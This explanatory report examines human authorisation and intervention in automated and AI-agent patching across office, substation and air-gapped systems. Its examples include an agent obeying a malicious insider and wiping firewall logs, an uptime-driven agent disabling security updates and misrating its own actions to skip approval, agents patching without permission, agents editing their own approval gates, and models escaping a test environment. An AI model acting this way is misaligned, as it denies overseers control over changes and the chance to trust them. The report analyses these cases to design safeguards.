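# Human Approval in Autonomous Patch Deployment for Sensitive and Air-Gapped Systems

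## How does a patch reach a fleet, and where are the decisions made?

A patch is a change to installed software that fixes a security flaw or other fault, or adds a feature. Attackers constantly search widely used programs for flaws, and each machine stays vulnerable to a flaw until it receives the fix. An organisation with thousands of computers therefore treats patching as routine maintenance of its fleet, the machines it updates through a common process.

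*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-40, defines patch management as identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying patches throughout an organisation. It says no organisation can keep up without automation, because there are too many machines, programs, flaws and patches. Software has been installing patches for years, but AI can now also choose a patch or write one. When the machines switch high-voltage lines or run a hospital's scanners, somebody has to decide which steps still need a person, either to authorise the change beforehand or to intervene once it is under way.

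A hypothetical electricity utility has 3,000 staff laptops and 40 internet-facing servers. It also has 600 substation controllers of many types, which open and close the breakers on its lines, and an air-gapped network of 80 machines, with no connection to any outside network. A flaw in a common piece of software could be present in all four groups, and the fix would reach each group by a different route and on a different date.

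### The stages of a patch

A patch goes through roughly the following stages, though the last is needed only when something has gone wrong. In a small organisation, one administrator may fill half of the roles in the right-hand column.

| Stage | Decision | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw reported | Is the report genuine, and how serious is the flaw? | The software's maintainers or the vendor's security team |
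| Fix written | Which change to the code removes the flaw? | A developer, with a colleague reviewing |
| Vendor release | When is the fix ready for customers, and what should the warning tell them? | The vendor |
| Acquisition | Does the flaw affect us, how urgent is it, and is this file authentic? | The operator's security team, with automated checks on the file |
| Testing | Does the patch break anything we run? | System administrators; for industrial equipment, control engineers and the vendor |
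| Approval | May the change go ahead, on which machines and when? | A change manager or board, with the owner of the affected service |
| Deployment | Should the rollout continue to the next group of machines? | Administrators, or a deployment tool following their settings |
| Verification | Has the patch taken effect everywhere? | Mostly a tool; administrators chase the failures |
| Rollback | Is the damage bad enough to undo the patch? | Operations staff on duty, with the service's owner |

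The utility has no say in what happens before the release of a patch for software it buys, and that stage can take a long time. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* follows two cases from 2026 in which AI-assisted review found flaws in components that hospitals and power grids depend on. The grid case concerned libIEC61850, an open-source library for the protocol that carries control and protection traffic inside substations. An attacker could exploit the worst of its four flaws without logging in. Sending a malformed message at the start of a connection was enough to run the attacker's code, at least on an unhardened laboratory build. In both cases the maintainers confirmed the findings and began committing fixes within a day.

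The reports' exact file and line references helped, but maintainers cannot count on getting them. In January 2026 the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports after a flood of worthless AI-written ones reduced the share confirmed as real vulnerabilities from above 15% to below 5%.

The long delay for libIEC61850 came after the fix. Corrections began to appear in public on 8 May, but the release containing them and the advisory explaining them came out 76 days later, on 23 July. In the hospital case, the fix to DCMTK, a medical-imaging toolkit, never got a numbered release, so the warning could only point hospitals to a snapshot of the source code. Even a prompt library release would have been only the first step. The manufacturer of a substation controller has to build the new library into its own product and test that product for conformance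 or safety. The utility then has to wait for a maintenance window, a period agreed in advance in which it may change or restart the system, and sometimes has to send someone to the site.

All of this counts towards the exposure window, the time from when a flaw becomes exploitable to when it is removed or mitigated on a given machine. Agarwal picked two cases, which can't establish an average, but they show that an operator can remove every approval step and still wait months for a patch to become available.

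When a release arrives, the utility first has to determine whether it is affected, which requires a software inventory down to individual packages and libraries. Then it chooses a response. It can install the patch, remove the software, or apply a mitigation, such as taking a server off the internet, that blocks exploitation without fixing the flaw. It can also accept the risk. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that every organisation does this by default, since all software may contain flaws that nobody has found yet.

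If the utility chooses to patch, it needs to check that the file is authentic, because a rogue source may have supplied it or an attacker may have tampered with it in transit. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend checking before testing and again before installation, preferably by automated means. Testing often overlaps with deployment. In a staged rollout, the patch goes to a small group of machines first, and larger groups receive it only if those machines keep working properly. For a big routine update, a first round among system administrators might last a few days and a second round among volunteers a few weeks. In an emergency, the first round may last between a few minutes and a few hours.

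SP 800-40 lists prioritising, scheduling, acquiring, validating and testing as common preparations for a patch, but it has no separate step for approval. It notes that many organisations schedule patches through change management, the general procedure by which they control alterations to their systems. Approval tends to be part of scheduling, so an organisation that automates its patch calendar can also automate its approvals without anyone having decided to.

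An installed patch may need a restart before it takes effect. Someone has to confirm that it has taken effect, and with thousands of machines they need a tool to do so. The checks continue afterwards because a user or an attacker can uninstall the patch, and restoring a backup can bring back the vulnerable version. Rollback means returning a machine to its state before the patch by uninstalling the patch, reverting to the previous version of the software, or restoring the whole machine from backup.

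### Scripts, rules and agents

People use "automated patching" to mean three different things. The simplest is a scheduled script, which might install every available update at 2 a.m. each Sunday. The person who wrote the script made all the decisions in advance, and it will install broken updates along with good ones.

A rule-based deployer tracks the state of the fleet and applies conditions that people have set. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft cloud service, is a typical example. Microsoft's *What is Windows Autopatch?* says that the service releases updates to one group of devices after another, and that customers can take driver updates automatically or control them through approvals. *Frequently Asked Questions about Windows Autopatch* adds that a device in an update policy receives only approved content of the type that the policy covers. *Windows updates API overview* describes rules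 that customers can write to send an alert or pause a deployment when devices begin rolling back. It also describes machine-learning models that look for devices likely to have trouble after an upgrade to Windows 11, so that the service can hold the upgrade back from them. These models don't make the deployer an agent, because their output feeds one fixed rule and the system cannot try something else.

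A patch agent is an AI system that can choose, write or install patches and has the access needed to act. Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe such systems in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They are usually built around a large language model connected to tools, memory and outside data, and can plan their own steps from a loose goal such as "minimise downtime for this server". In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, a malicious insider asks an update agent with broad write access to company devices to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it. A scheduled script could not go wrong in this way because it cannot take requests.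 The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out the utility's substations.

Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent* describes an AI tool, still in preview, that ranks the flaws on an organisation's Windows devices and suggests remedies. For flaws that score 9.0 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale, it recommends an expedited update. An administrator has to start each run, read the suggestions and carry them out, and marking a suggestion as applied changes nothing on any device. Despite its name, the tool is an adviser rather than a patch agent, because it cannot install updates. It still influences patching, since its ranking determines which flaws a busy administrator sees first.

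### Whose code is it?

Most patches come from the vendor that wrote the software, which tests the fix and sends the same file to every customer. The utility decides whether and when to install the file but rarely inspects its contents. If the patch is faulty, another customer may well discover the problem first.

Now suppose that some of the 40 servers run an outage map that the utility's own developers wrote, so no vendor will release a fix for it. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for AI to do much of the work of fixing such software. Users describe a fault in ordinary language. AI agents ask for missing details, try to reproduce the fault and classify it by type, severity and priority. A language model then drafts a patch, a developer reviews and verifies it, and an automated pipeline tests and deploys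 it. The full framework is a proposal, though the researchers report early trials of some of its main components.

Under such a scheme, one organisation writes, releases and acquires the patch, perhaps within an hour. The developer who reviews the patch replaces the vendor's quality control and may also be the last person to check it before it goes live. No other customer runs the code, so nobody else will find a fault first. A human check therefore matters more here than the same check on a vendor's patch that a million machines have already installed.

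AI-written patches are much less likely for the substation controllers. Agarwal notes that most hospitals and utilities cannot rebuild the products they bought. Souppaya and Scarfone add that in heavily regulated sectors, a customer who installs updates ahead of the manufacturer's schedule may void the warranty and lose future support.

### Offices, substations and the air gap

Restarts and bad patches cause little disruption in office IT. A laptop can restart over lunch, and Microsoft says that on eligible Windows 11 machines, the planned security updates take effect without a restart in eight months of the year. If a patch breaks a laptop, the helpdesk restores it or hands over a spare.

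Substation controllers are operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains why office IT practices do harm there. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, and a reboot is usually unacceptable. Office IT is mainly concerned with protecting data, whereas OT puts human safety first and protection of the process second. A patch may close a vulnerability but create a greater risk to safety or production, for instance by disabling some of a control program's functions.

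OT equipment is also harder to patch because it is older and more varied. Office equipment typically lasts three to five years and OT equipment 10 to 15, sometimes longer, so many OT systems run operating systems that no longer receive patches. The software and protocols are often proprietary, and support may come from a single vendor. This variety makes a staged rollout less informative. If 30 of the utility's laptops take a patch without trouble, that is decent evidence about the other 2,970, but a clean result on one make of controller shows very little about another make. The 600 controllers are in effect several small fleets, each with its own vendor, patches and tests.

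Rollback is harder too. A controller may be in a remote substation that takes an engineer hours to reach. NIST notes that operators may struggle even to rehearse a recovery because of operational and safety requirements. Restoring the old software also can't repair physical damage, such as a burned-out transformer.

In its 2023 guide, NIST advises that knowledgeable OT staff should decide when and how to deploy patches, and should deploy them during planned outages. It also suggests that organisations consider keeping automated patching for OT separate from automated patching for other systems. The guide is due for replacement, and in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on several technologies in OT, including AI.

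An air gap limits a machine's connections, and any kind of machine can have one. The utility's 80 isolated machines could be ordinary PCs, which restart as easily as any laptop and endanger nobody when they do. But no vendor or cloud service can reach them, so somebody has to carry each patch in, for example on removable media, and anything a rollback might need must already be on the isolated side. How old and varied the machines are depends on what the utility has installed, but every patch reaches them later than it reaches the laptops.

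For a fleet this mixed, Souppaya and Scarfone recommend maintenance groups, sets of machines with similar needs and a common plan. Their sample groups resemble the utility's own. Staff laptops tolerate downtime. Data-centre machines wait for scheduled outages except in an emergency. Legacy OT has no patches available and relies on network isolation and physical security. Each group has plans for routine patching, emergency patching, flaws that have no working patch yet, and machines that are hard to patch. Organisations need to make these plans before a flaw turns up because they do not have the time, expertise or tools to assess every new vulnerability from scratch.

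## What is the difference between authorising a patch and intervening in its deployment?

Authorisation is the permission an accountable person gives before a change begins. Intervention is what a person does during or after deployment: performing a step, or pausing, stopping or reversing the rollout. People discussing "human oversight" tend to conflate the two, but an organisation can have either without the other.

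The control on configuration changes in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, lists approving proposed changes, implementing approved ones and monitoring the activity as separate duties. One enhancement to the control, included in the baseline for high-impact systems, OT among them, has software block every change until the designated approvals arrive. Another, which is in no baseline, has automated tools deploy an updated configuration to every installed machine. Software can therefore block a change until a person approves it, then install it with no person involved.

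### Four cases at the utility

Suppose a vendor releases a firmware fix for one make of the utility's substation controllers. The change manager and the head of grid operations approve its installation at a particular substation during a planned outage. An engineer drives out, installs it and checks that the breakers still respond. In this case, people both authorise the change and carry it out by hand.

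The head of IT approves the laptops' monthly security update on a Tuesday afternoon, and a deployment tool installs it on 3,000 machines overnight with nobody watching. This update is just as authorised as the controller patch, although nobody intervenes after the approval.

Suppose a patch agent that maintains the outage-map servers finds a vulnerable library and starts replacing it without anyone's permission. The administrator on duty sees the job on a dashboard with a stop button. Pressing the button would be an intervention, but if she decides the job looks harmless and leaves it alone, the update goes ahead and still nobody has authorised it. She may have no right to authorise it, since she doesn't own the outage map and may not know that the control room needs it for tonight's storm.

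The following week the agent does the same thing at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody is on shift. The utility finds out on Monday from a log, or from customers who can't load the map. Nobody gave permission or had a chance to stop it.

A change is not authorised just because a person carries it out. An engineer who loads untested firmware onto a controller on his own initiative has made an unauthorised change, even though he performed every step himself.

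Authorisation and intervention catch different problems. Whoever authorises a patch can use what the utility knows in advance, such as test results, the weather forecast and which other lines are out of service, but can't see a fault that appears three days after installation. Someone who intervenes can respond to that fault, but only once it has begun to do harm. They may also have too little time, because agents can work faster than people can monitor them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn. A stop button doesn't help if the change finishes in four seconds. The weekday outage-map update was safer than the Sunday one only if the administrator had time to notice it, understand it and act.

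### One change, a class of changes, or an emergency

IT departments already describe the main forms of authorisation with terms from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services.

| Form of authorisation | ITIL term | When a person gives permission | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-change approval | Normal change | Separately for each change, after an assessment | New firmware for one make of controller |
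| Standing authorisation | Standard change | Once, for a defined class of changes | Routine laptop updates |
| Emergency authorisation | Emergency change | Quickly, for one urgent change, with a full review later | Fix for a server flaw that attackers are using |

ITIL calls the person or group that authorises a change the "change authority". *Change Enablement*, a process guide from Metro State University in the United States, explains that normal changes need more assessment where the risk is higher. Standard changes are routine and low-risk and follow a documented procedure, so they need no fresh assessment each time. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a change-management product, adds that a standard change has repeatable steps and a proven history of success. It is pre-approved, so it does not require sign-off from peers or the change advisory board.

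The type of change depends on the machine as well as the patch. The same fix could be a standard change on the laptops and a normal one on the controllers. A patch that an agent has just written for the outage map is hard to call standard, because it has no history of success anywhere, even if the agent has written hundreds of other patches.

ITIL 4, the version that Metro State follows, encourages organisations to move authorisation away from central boards, for example to peer review or automated testing. In peer review, a named person still agrees to the change. An automated test involves no such person, so passing it can count as authorisation only if someone with authority has already given standing authorisation for changes that pass.

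In an emergency, assessment and authorisation happen faster, and only the documentation and full review wait until afterwards. If the duty manager approves a server patch by phone at 2 a.m., the utility has authorised it. If an agent installs the patch first and the manager looks at it on Monday, the manager can endorse or reverse the result but can't authorise it retrospectively. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend an emergency plan for each maintenance group, with a timeframe for every action and a process for deciding when to switch plans. Once someone with the authority to approve the patches has signed such a plan, it can serve as a standing authorisation for emergencies, so the utility could avoid the phone call.

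ITIL's terminology may change slightly. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* reported that the new version initially left the existing practice guides unchanged, with updated terminology and some material on AI due in the second half of 2026.

### Levels of automation, and the loop

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and machines comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels of automation. At level one, a person does everything. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, the computer carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At level seven, the computer does the whole job and then tells the person. Above that, the person learns less and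 less, until at level ten the computer decides both whether to act and whether to report it.

Per-change approval fits level five, and the outage-map update that the administrator could have stopped is close to level six. The laptop rollout fits badly. It counts as level seven because the tool installs overnight and reports in the morning, while the unauthorised Sunday update, which left only a log entry, is level seven or eight. The two rank about the same even though the head of IT approved only the laptop rollout, because the scale covers only what people do around the moment of action. That was reasonable for undersea work, where the operator of a remote arm typically gives the commands, watches the result and takes over if something goes wrong, so the same person gives permission and intervenes. At a utility, permission and intervention may come from different departments, weeks apart.

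Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer way to decide which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In patching, these correspond to finding the affected machines, ranking the flaws, choosing a response and installing it. Microsoft's remediation tool, for example, automates the ranking but not the installing. Per-change approval fits between choosing and installing. A standing authorisation still has no natural place in the sequence, because the head of IT may sign it in January, before anyone has found the flaw it will cover in March.

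Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to one-dimensional scales in a 2020 paper hosted by the STS Roundtable, because they can represent only situations in which more automation brings less human control. Shneiderman also notes that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels. The laptop rollout supports the objection, because it is far more automated than an engineer's unofficial firmware upgrade and the utility's management has far more control over it.

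Aviation has two terms that come closer. Under management-by-consent, automation can't act until the pilot agrees. Under management-by-exception, it can start an action on its own, and the pilot steps in if necessary. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mostly because they wanted to keep control. They leaned more towards exception when time pressure was high, workload was heavy or tasks were less critical. For an urgent patch to a substation controller, the time pressure would favour exception, but the critical nature of the task would favour consent. The survey measured pilots' preferences but didn't test which method produced fewer accidents. It also assumed a pilot in the cockpit, whereas a fleet of devices may have nobody watching.

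People who write about AI more often describe a human as "in the loop", meaning the system can't proceed without them, or "on the loop", meaning they watch and can step in. Neither term indicates whether anyone authorised the patch. "In the loop" covers the manager who approves a controller patch, the engineer who installs it and a trainee who clicks "continue" with no authority over the machine. "On the loop" covers an administrator watching either the approved laptop rollout or the outage-map update that nobody approved.

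*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, also blurs the difference between authorisation and intervention by describing approval gates as "intervention points". It lists three common designs. An agent can pause for confirmation before every consequential action, which is authorisation if the person confirming has the right to give it. It can act and then present the results for review, which allows only intervention. Or it can run alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. This third design combines standing authorisation for ordinary work with per-change approval for the rest.

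*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI agents in companies, makes the distinction more clearly by separating an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. Before a sensitive action, such as restarting a safety-critical industrial process, the agent has to wait for an answer. A refusal ends the operation. If nobody answers in time, the system ends the operation or keeps it on hold, depending on its settings. At Sheridan and Verplank's level six, by contrast, the operation goes ahead if nobody answers.

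Users of coding agents seem to move from approval towards intervention as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from roughly 5% of turns to 9%. Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. A developer at a keyboard usually both gives permission and watches the agent work. The utility can't assume that someone will be watching its servers just because it has stopped asking for approvals.

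### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Their advice on approval appears under the heading "Human in the loop", which covers supervision, approval and review together, but the individual recommendations are more precise:

- System designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. They don't leave that decision to the agent.
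- An agent can't carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval.
- Organisations class an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match.

The agencies give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need a checkpoint. They also want organisations to clearly assign responsibility for errors.

One of the agencies' examples shows why the agent shouldn't decide when to ask for approval. An agent whose goal is to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. If it also rated the impact of its own actions, it could classify this as a minor settings change and never ask for approval. The agencies also want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain, which relies partly on the agent's own judgement. Both pieces of advice can be followed if the agent can ask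 for more approvals than the rules require but never fewer.

Basing approval rules on the type of action is also safer than basing them on predicted severity. *AgenticVM* (2026) describes an AI system for handling software flaws that estimates severity scores before the official ones appear, with 89.3% accuracy. These estimates are useful for deciding what to look at first, but if they determined which changes needed approval, an error could let a dangerous change through without it. The system instead requires human approval for every destructive action.

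Patches across the utility's fleet rank differently when sorted by impact, likelihood of failure and reversibility. A failed laptop patch affects one employee and is easy to undo. A failed controller patch could black out a district and may take hours to reverse, and the likelihood of failure is harder to estimate.

The agencies that want agents kept to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks also explain how to approve high-impact actions, because an agent given a low-risk job might move on to riskier activities. Their design advice asks for controls that prevent it from doing so by itself. On this reading, approval is a safeguard against an agent going beyond its assigned job, and requiring approval for a dangerous job doesn't make that job suitable for an agent. Approval may make a bad controller patch less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of homes that could lose power if the patch fails.

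Installing patches on critical systems therefore doesn't qualify as low-risk, but some of the work around it might. An agent could match vendor advisories against the utility's inventory and draft a change request. After a person approves the request, a rule-based deployer or an engineer could install the patch. Even this may fail the "non-sensitive" half of the test, because an attacker could use a list of unpatched flaws in a power grid. Testing patches on spare laptops is an easier place to start.

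In a statement on 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked for approval points for higher-risk activities and, separately, for ways to interrupt or halt an agent. It also recommended starting with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve. The directorate was responding to a test at OpenAI in which AI models exploited an unknown flaw to escape their testing environment, reached the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The incident shows why an organisation needs both approval points and a way to halt an agent, because an agent that has left its permitted route may never reach an approval point.

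### "The system decided"

The strictest argument for human authorisation is about accountability. Tran, in *Why Ungoverned Autonomous Security Decisions Are a Liability in Critical Infrastructure*, imagines an audit after an automated change. The log shows that the system acted, and the auditor asks who approved the action. Software can't hold responsibility, so answering "the system decided" leaves the record incomplete. According to Tran, the NERC CIP rules for North America's bulk electricity system, the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems and NIST's guide to OT security all emphasise documented authorisation, testing and accountability for security changes.

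Tran is a product marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells management software in which an administrator initiates every action. The company therefore has an interest in the conclusion that a person should start each change, although the argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. The argument's own premises don't support that conclusion. An auditor who wants to know who gave permission needs a name, a date and a scope, which can all be recorded without a person starting each patch. Tran concedes that automated workflows can support governance if they include policy-based approvals, staged deployment, maintenance-window controls and detailed logs.

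A signed standing policy can meet the demand. Suppose the utility's log records that the deployment tool installed an update on 412 laptops at 2:10 a.m., under a policy that the head of IT signed on 3 March. The auditor then knows to ask the head of IT, who never saw this update but is accountable for choosing the class of changes and the limits on it. Organisations already accept this arrangement when they use standard changes. Per-change approval adds a person's judgement about the individual patch, though a manager who clears 200 requests a week may apply little judgement to each one.

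The reply is weaker when a patch agent carries out the policy. A rule-based deployer applies "install vendor security updates on laptops after the test group passes" the same way every night. An agent whose policy says "install updates when it is safe" has to work out what "safe" means. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, and that chains of delegation between agents can make it hard to tell which component caused an error. The head of IT couldn't have known in March what that policy would permit in June, so the system would have made the decision even though the log contained a signature.

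A standing policy therefore answers the accountability argument only if a person or simpler software can verify, without relying on the agent, that a patch falls within the policy. The agencies recommend checking an agent's identity and authorisation again for each request, at a central point. A person can still give permission just once under this recommendation, provided that a machine checks every patch against that permission.

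### Who can change the rules?

The agent must also not be able to change the policy. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, examine this problem in software delivery pipelines, which automatically build, test and release code. They define "authority transfer" as the delegation of operational decisions from human-controlled pipelines to agents, under specified constraints and with some form of recourse. For a patch, the constraints are part of the authorisation, and recourse means people can still intervene in the deployment.

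Barnes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority an agent might hold. Data-plane authority lets it act within one run of the pipeline, for example by writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority lets it change the pipeline itself, including deployment policies, approval gates and the thresholds that trigger a rollback. An agent that drafts a fix for the outage map needs only data-plane authority. If it could also edit the list of changes that need approval, it could authorise its own fix.

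None of the systems examined lets an agent make control-plane changes without human approval. The evidence covers selected research prototypes and commercial products and comes partly from vendors' public documents, so the finding doesn't rule out looser arrangements inside companies. The finding also means that safety currently depends mostly on the controls around the agents. None of the systems relied on formal verification of the agent's behaviour or on safety constraints independent of the surrounding infrastructure.

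Intervention also needs clear authority. Barnes and colleagues point out that if an agent and an on-call engineer both seem to be in charge during an incident, they may delay the response or work against each other. The utility should decide in advance who may halt a rollout, because stopping one halfway leaves some machines exposed and the fleet running two versions.

Their larger worry is gradual escalation. An organisation lets an agent write patches, then edit the workflow that tests them, then adjust deployment thresholds. Each step looks reasonable, but together they can move control over releases from people to the agent without anyone choosing this. One defence is to require separate approval for every extension of the agent's authority. If the agent proposes pausing a laptop rollout at 5% failures instead of 2%, the request should go to the person who signed the policy, even when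 the agent has a good reason.

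## What does waiting for approval cost?

While a patch waits for approval, attackers can still exploit the flaw it fixes. If the utility's change manager is away until Thursday, the flaw stays open until then. Supporters of autonomous patching argue that these delays now do more harm than the mistakes the manager would catch, so software should patch the whole fleet as soon as a fix is available.

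### The case for not waiting

Releasing a patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see where the flaw was. Agarwal gives the example of an update that the software company Ivanti shipped in February 2025, which looked routine. The security firm Mandiant assessed that a group linked to China had probably studied the update, and by mid-March the group was breaking into Ivanti appliances. The advisory explaining the flaw came weeks later. Customers who installed the update in February were protected, but those who ranked patches by urgency had no reason to install it quickly.

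AI makes this kind of attack faster. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can use AI to discover flaws and develop exploits within hours. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of the annual breach study by the US telecoms company Verizon, reports that the time to compromise a system has fallen from months to hours. Neither figure is an average for newly disclosed flaws. ThaiCERT also overstates AI's role, because Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes. A few hours is still a reasonable worst case to plan for with an internet-facing server.

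There are also far more patches than before. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) cites Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. At ten minutes each, a thousand fixes would take one person over four working weeks to assess, and by then the next thousand would have arrived. In practice, a manager approves them as a bundle without reading them, so approval adds delay but very little judgement.

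Reviewing only the most serious flaws doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can chain several minor flaws into a severe attack. For this reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to quickly patch or mitigate flaws of every severity in internet-facing services. Organisations also have to act quickly across the whole fleet, because an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine to get in.

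Verizon's figures suggest that defenders are falling behind. They concern the KEV catalogue, the list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully remediated just 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, as CyberScoop reports. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43. (The breach study as a whole draws on a separate sample of over 31,000 incidents in 145 countries.)

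Some of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the findings. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) says that Qualys contributed an analysis of more than a billion anonymised remediation records, covering four years' editions of the study. Qualys sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers decide they are too slow. Records of what happened on real machines are still better evidence than a vendor's survey of whether managers feel overwhelmed. But organisations that pay for scanning may not be typical, and the records show that a patch was late without showing why.

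If a patch breaks a web server, a utility can usually roll it back the same afternoon, but it can't recall stolen customer records. Supporters of autonomous patching therefore consider a few short outages a year acceptable in exchange for fixing every vulnerability on the day its patch comes out.

### What attackers' agents did in autumn 2026

The threat became more concrete in late 2026, when attackers began using agentic offensive frameworks. These programs let AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion, such as searching for weaknesses and moving from one machine to the next. Developers built many of them for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems.

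CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The agency declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

The NCSC observed the same pattern in Britain, with a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency found that the AI frameworks used in these attacks work faster than unaided human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

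Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes highly automated intrusions that use ARTEX, the most prominent of the frameworks, and similar tools. *AI Attacks on OT*, a review of the official reports by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives details from Google's cases since late August. In one, an agent tested its permissions on Amazon's cloud service 27 times in 23 seconds. Google assessed attackers' use of the frameworks as early-stage, unsophisticated and noisy, but successful. In November, Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported that Google had also seen criminal and state-backed groups adopting systems of several cooperating agents.

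Ampyx Cyber also cites Microsoft's account of a China-aligned group that used ARTEX to try to sign in to Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases the group gained privileged access to cloud infrastructure within three hours of first contact. A change board that meets once a week is too slow to respond to attacks at that speed.

But faster board approval would not have stopped those sign-in attempts either, because a patch doesn't fix a guessed or stolen password. CISA says the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the vulnerabilities that attackers target. The NCSC's list of weaknesses, reproduced by Ampyx Cyber, includes credentials left in code repositories, misconfigured cloud infrastructure and missing authentication. For most of these, a person has to correct a setting or withdraw a key.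 Faster patching would therefore prevent fewer break-ins than the rise in attacks suggests.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws vendors were finding. Three weeks later the NCSC announced its marked rise. The two findings are compatible, because attackers with AI tools can break into more organisations through leaked keys and weak settings without exploiting most of the newly patched flaws.

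That may not last. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, to which the NCSC responded on 1 December. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and its fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier the same year, never succeeded.

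The network had no defenders watching it, and the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial internal access than the institute had intended. The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, but it expects openly available models to reach similar ability during 2027. If they do, hardly any attackers will lack the money or skill to exploit a flaw that an organisation leaves open for six weeks.

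### Governments now accept more outages

Official advice has moved towards faster patching, at least for machines exposed to the internet. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes the coming wave to technical debt, the backlog of faults that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. AI can exploit that backlog at scale. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, expects a rush of updates across every layer of technology as researchers uncover old flaws in quick succession, and wants organisations to prepare before it arrives.

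The NCSC's general policy is to update by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Under such a policy, staff at a utility have to justify leaving a laptop unpatched, but they may have to justify patching a substation controller. By December the agency was asking organisations to patch whatever they expose to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies.

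The Australian Cyber Security Centre addresses approval more directly. It tells boards to increase their "risk appetite" for brief outages of internet-facing services caused by rapid patching, more frequent maintenance windows or a bad patch. It also tells organisations to patch these services automatically if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or rollback is easy.

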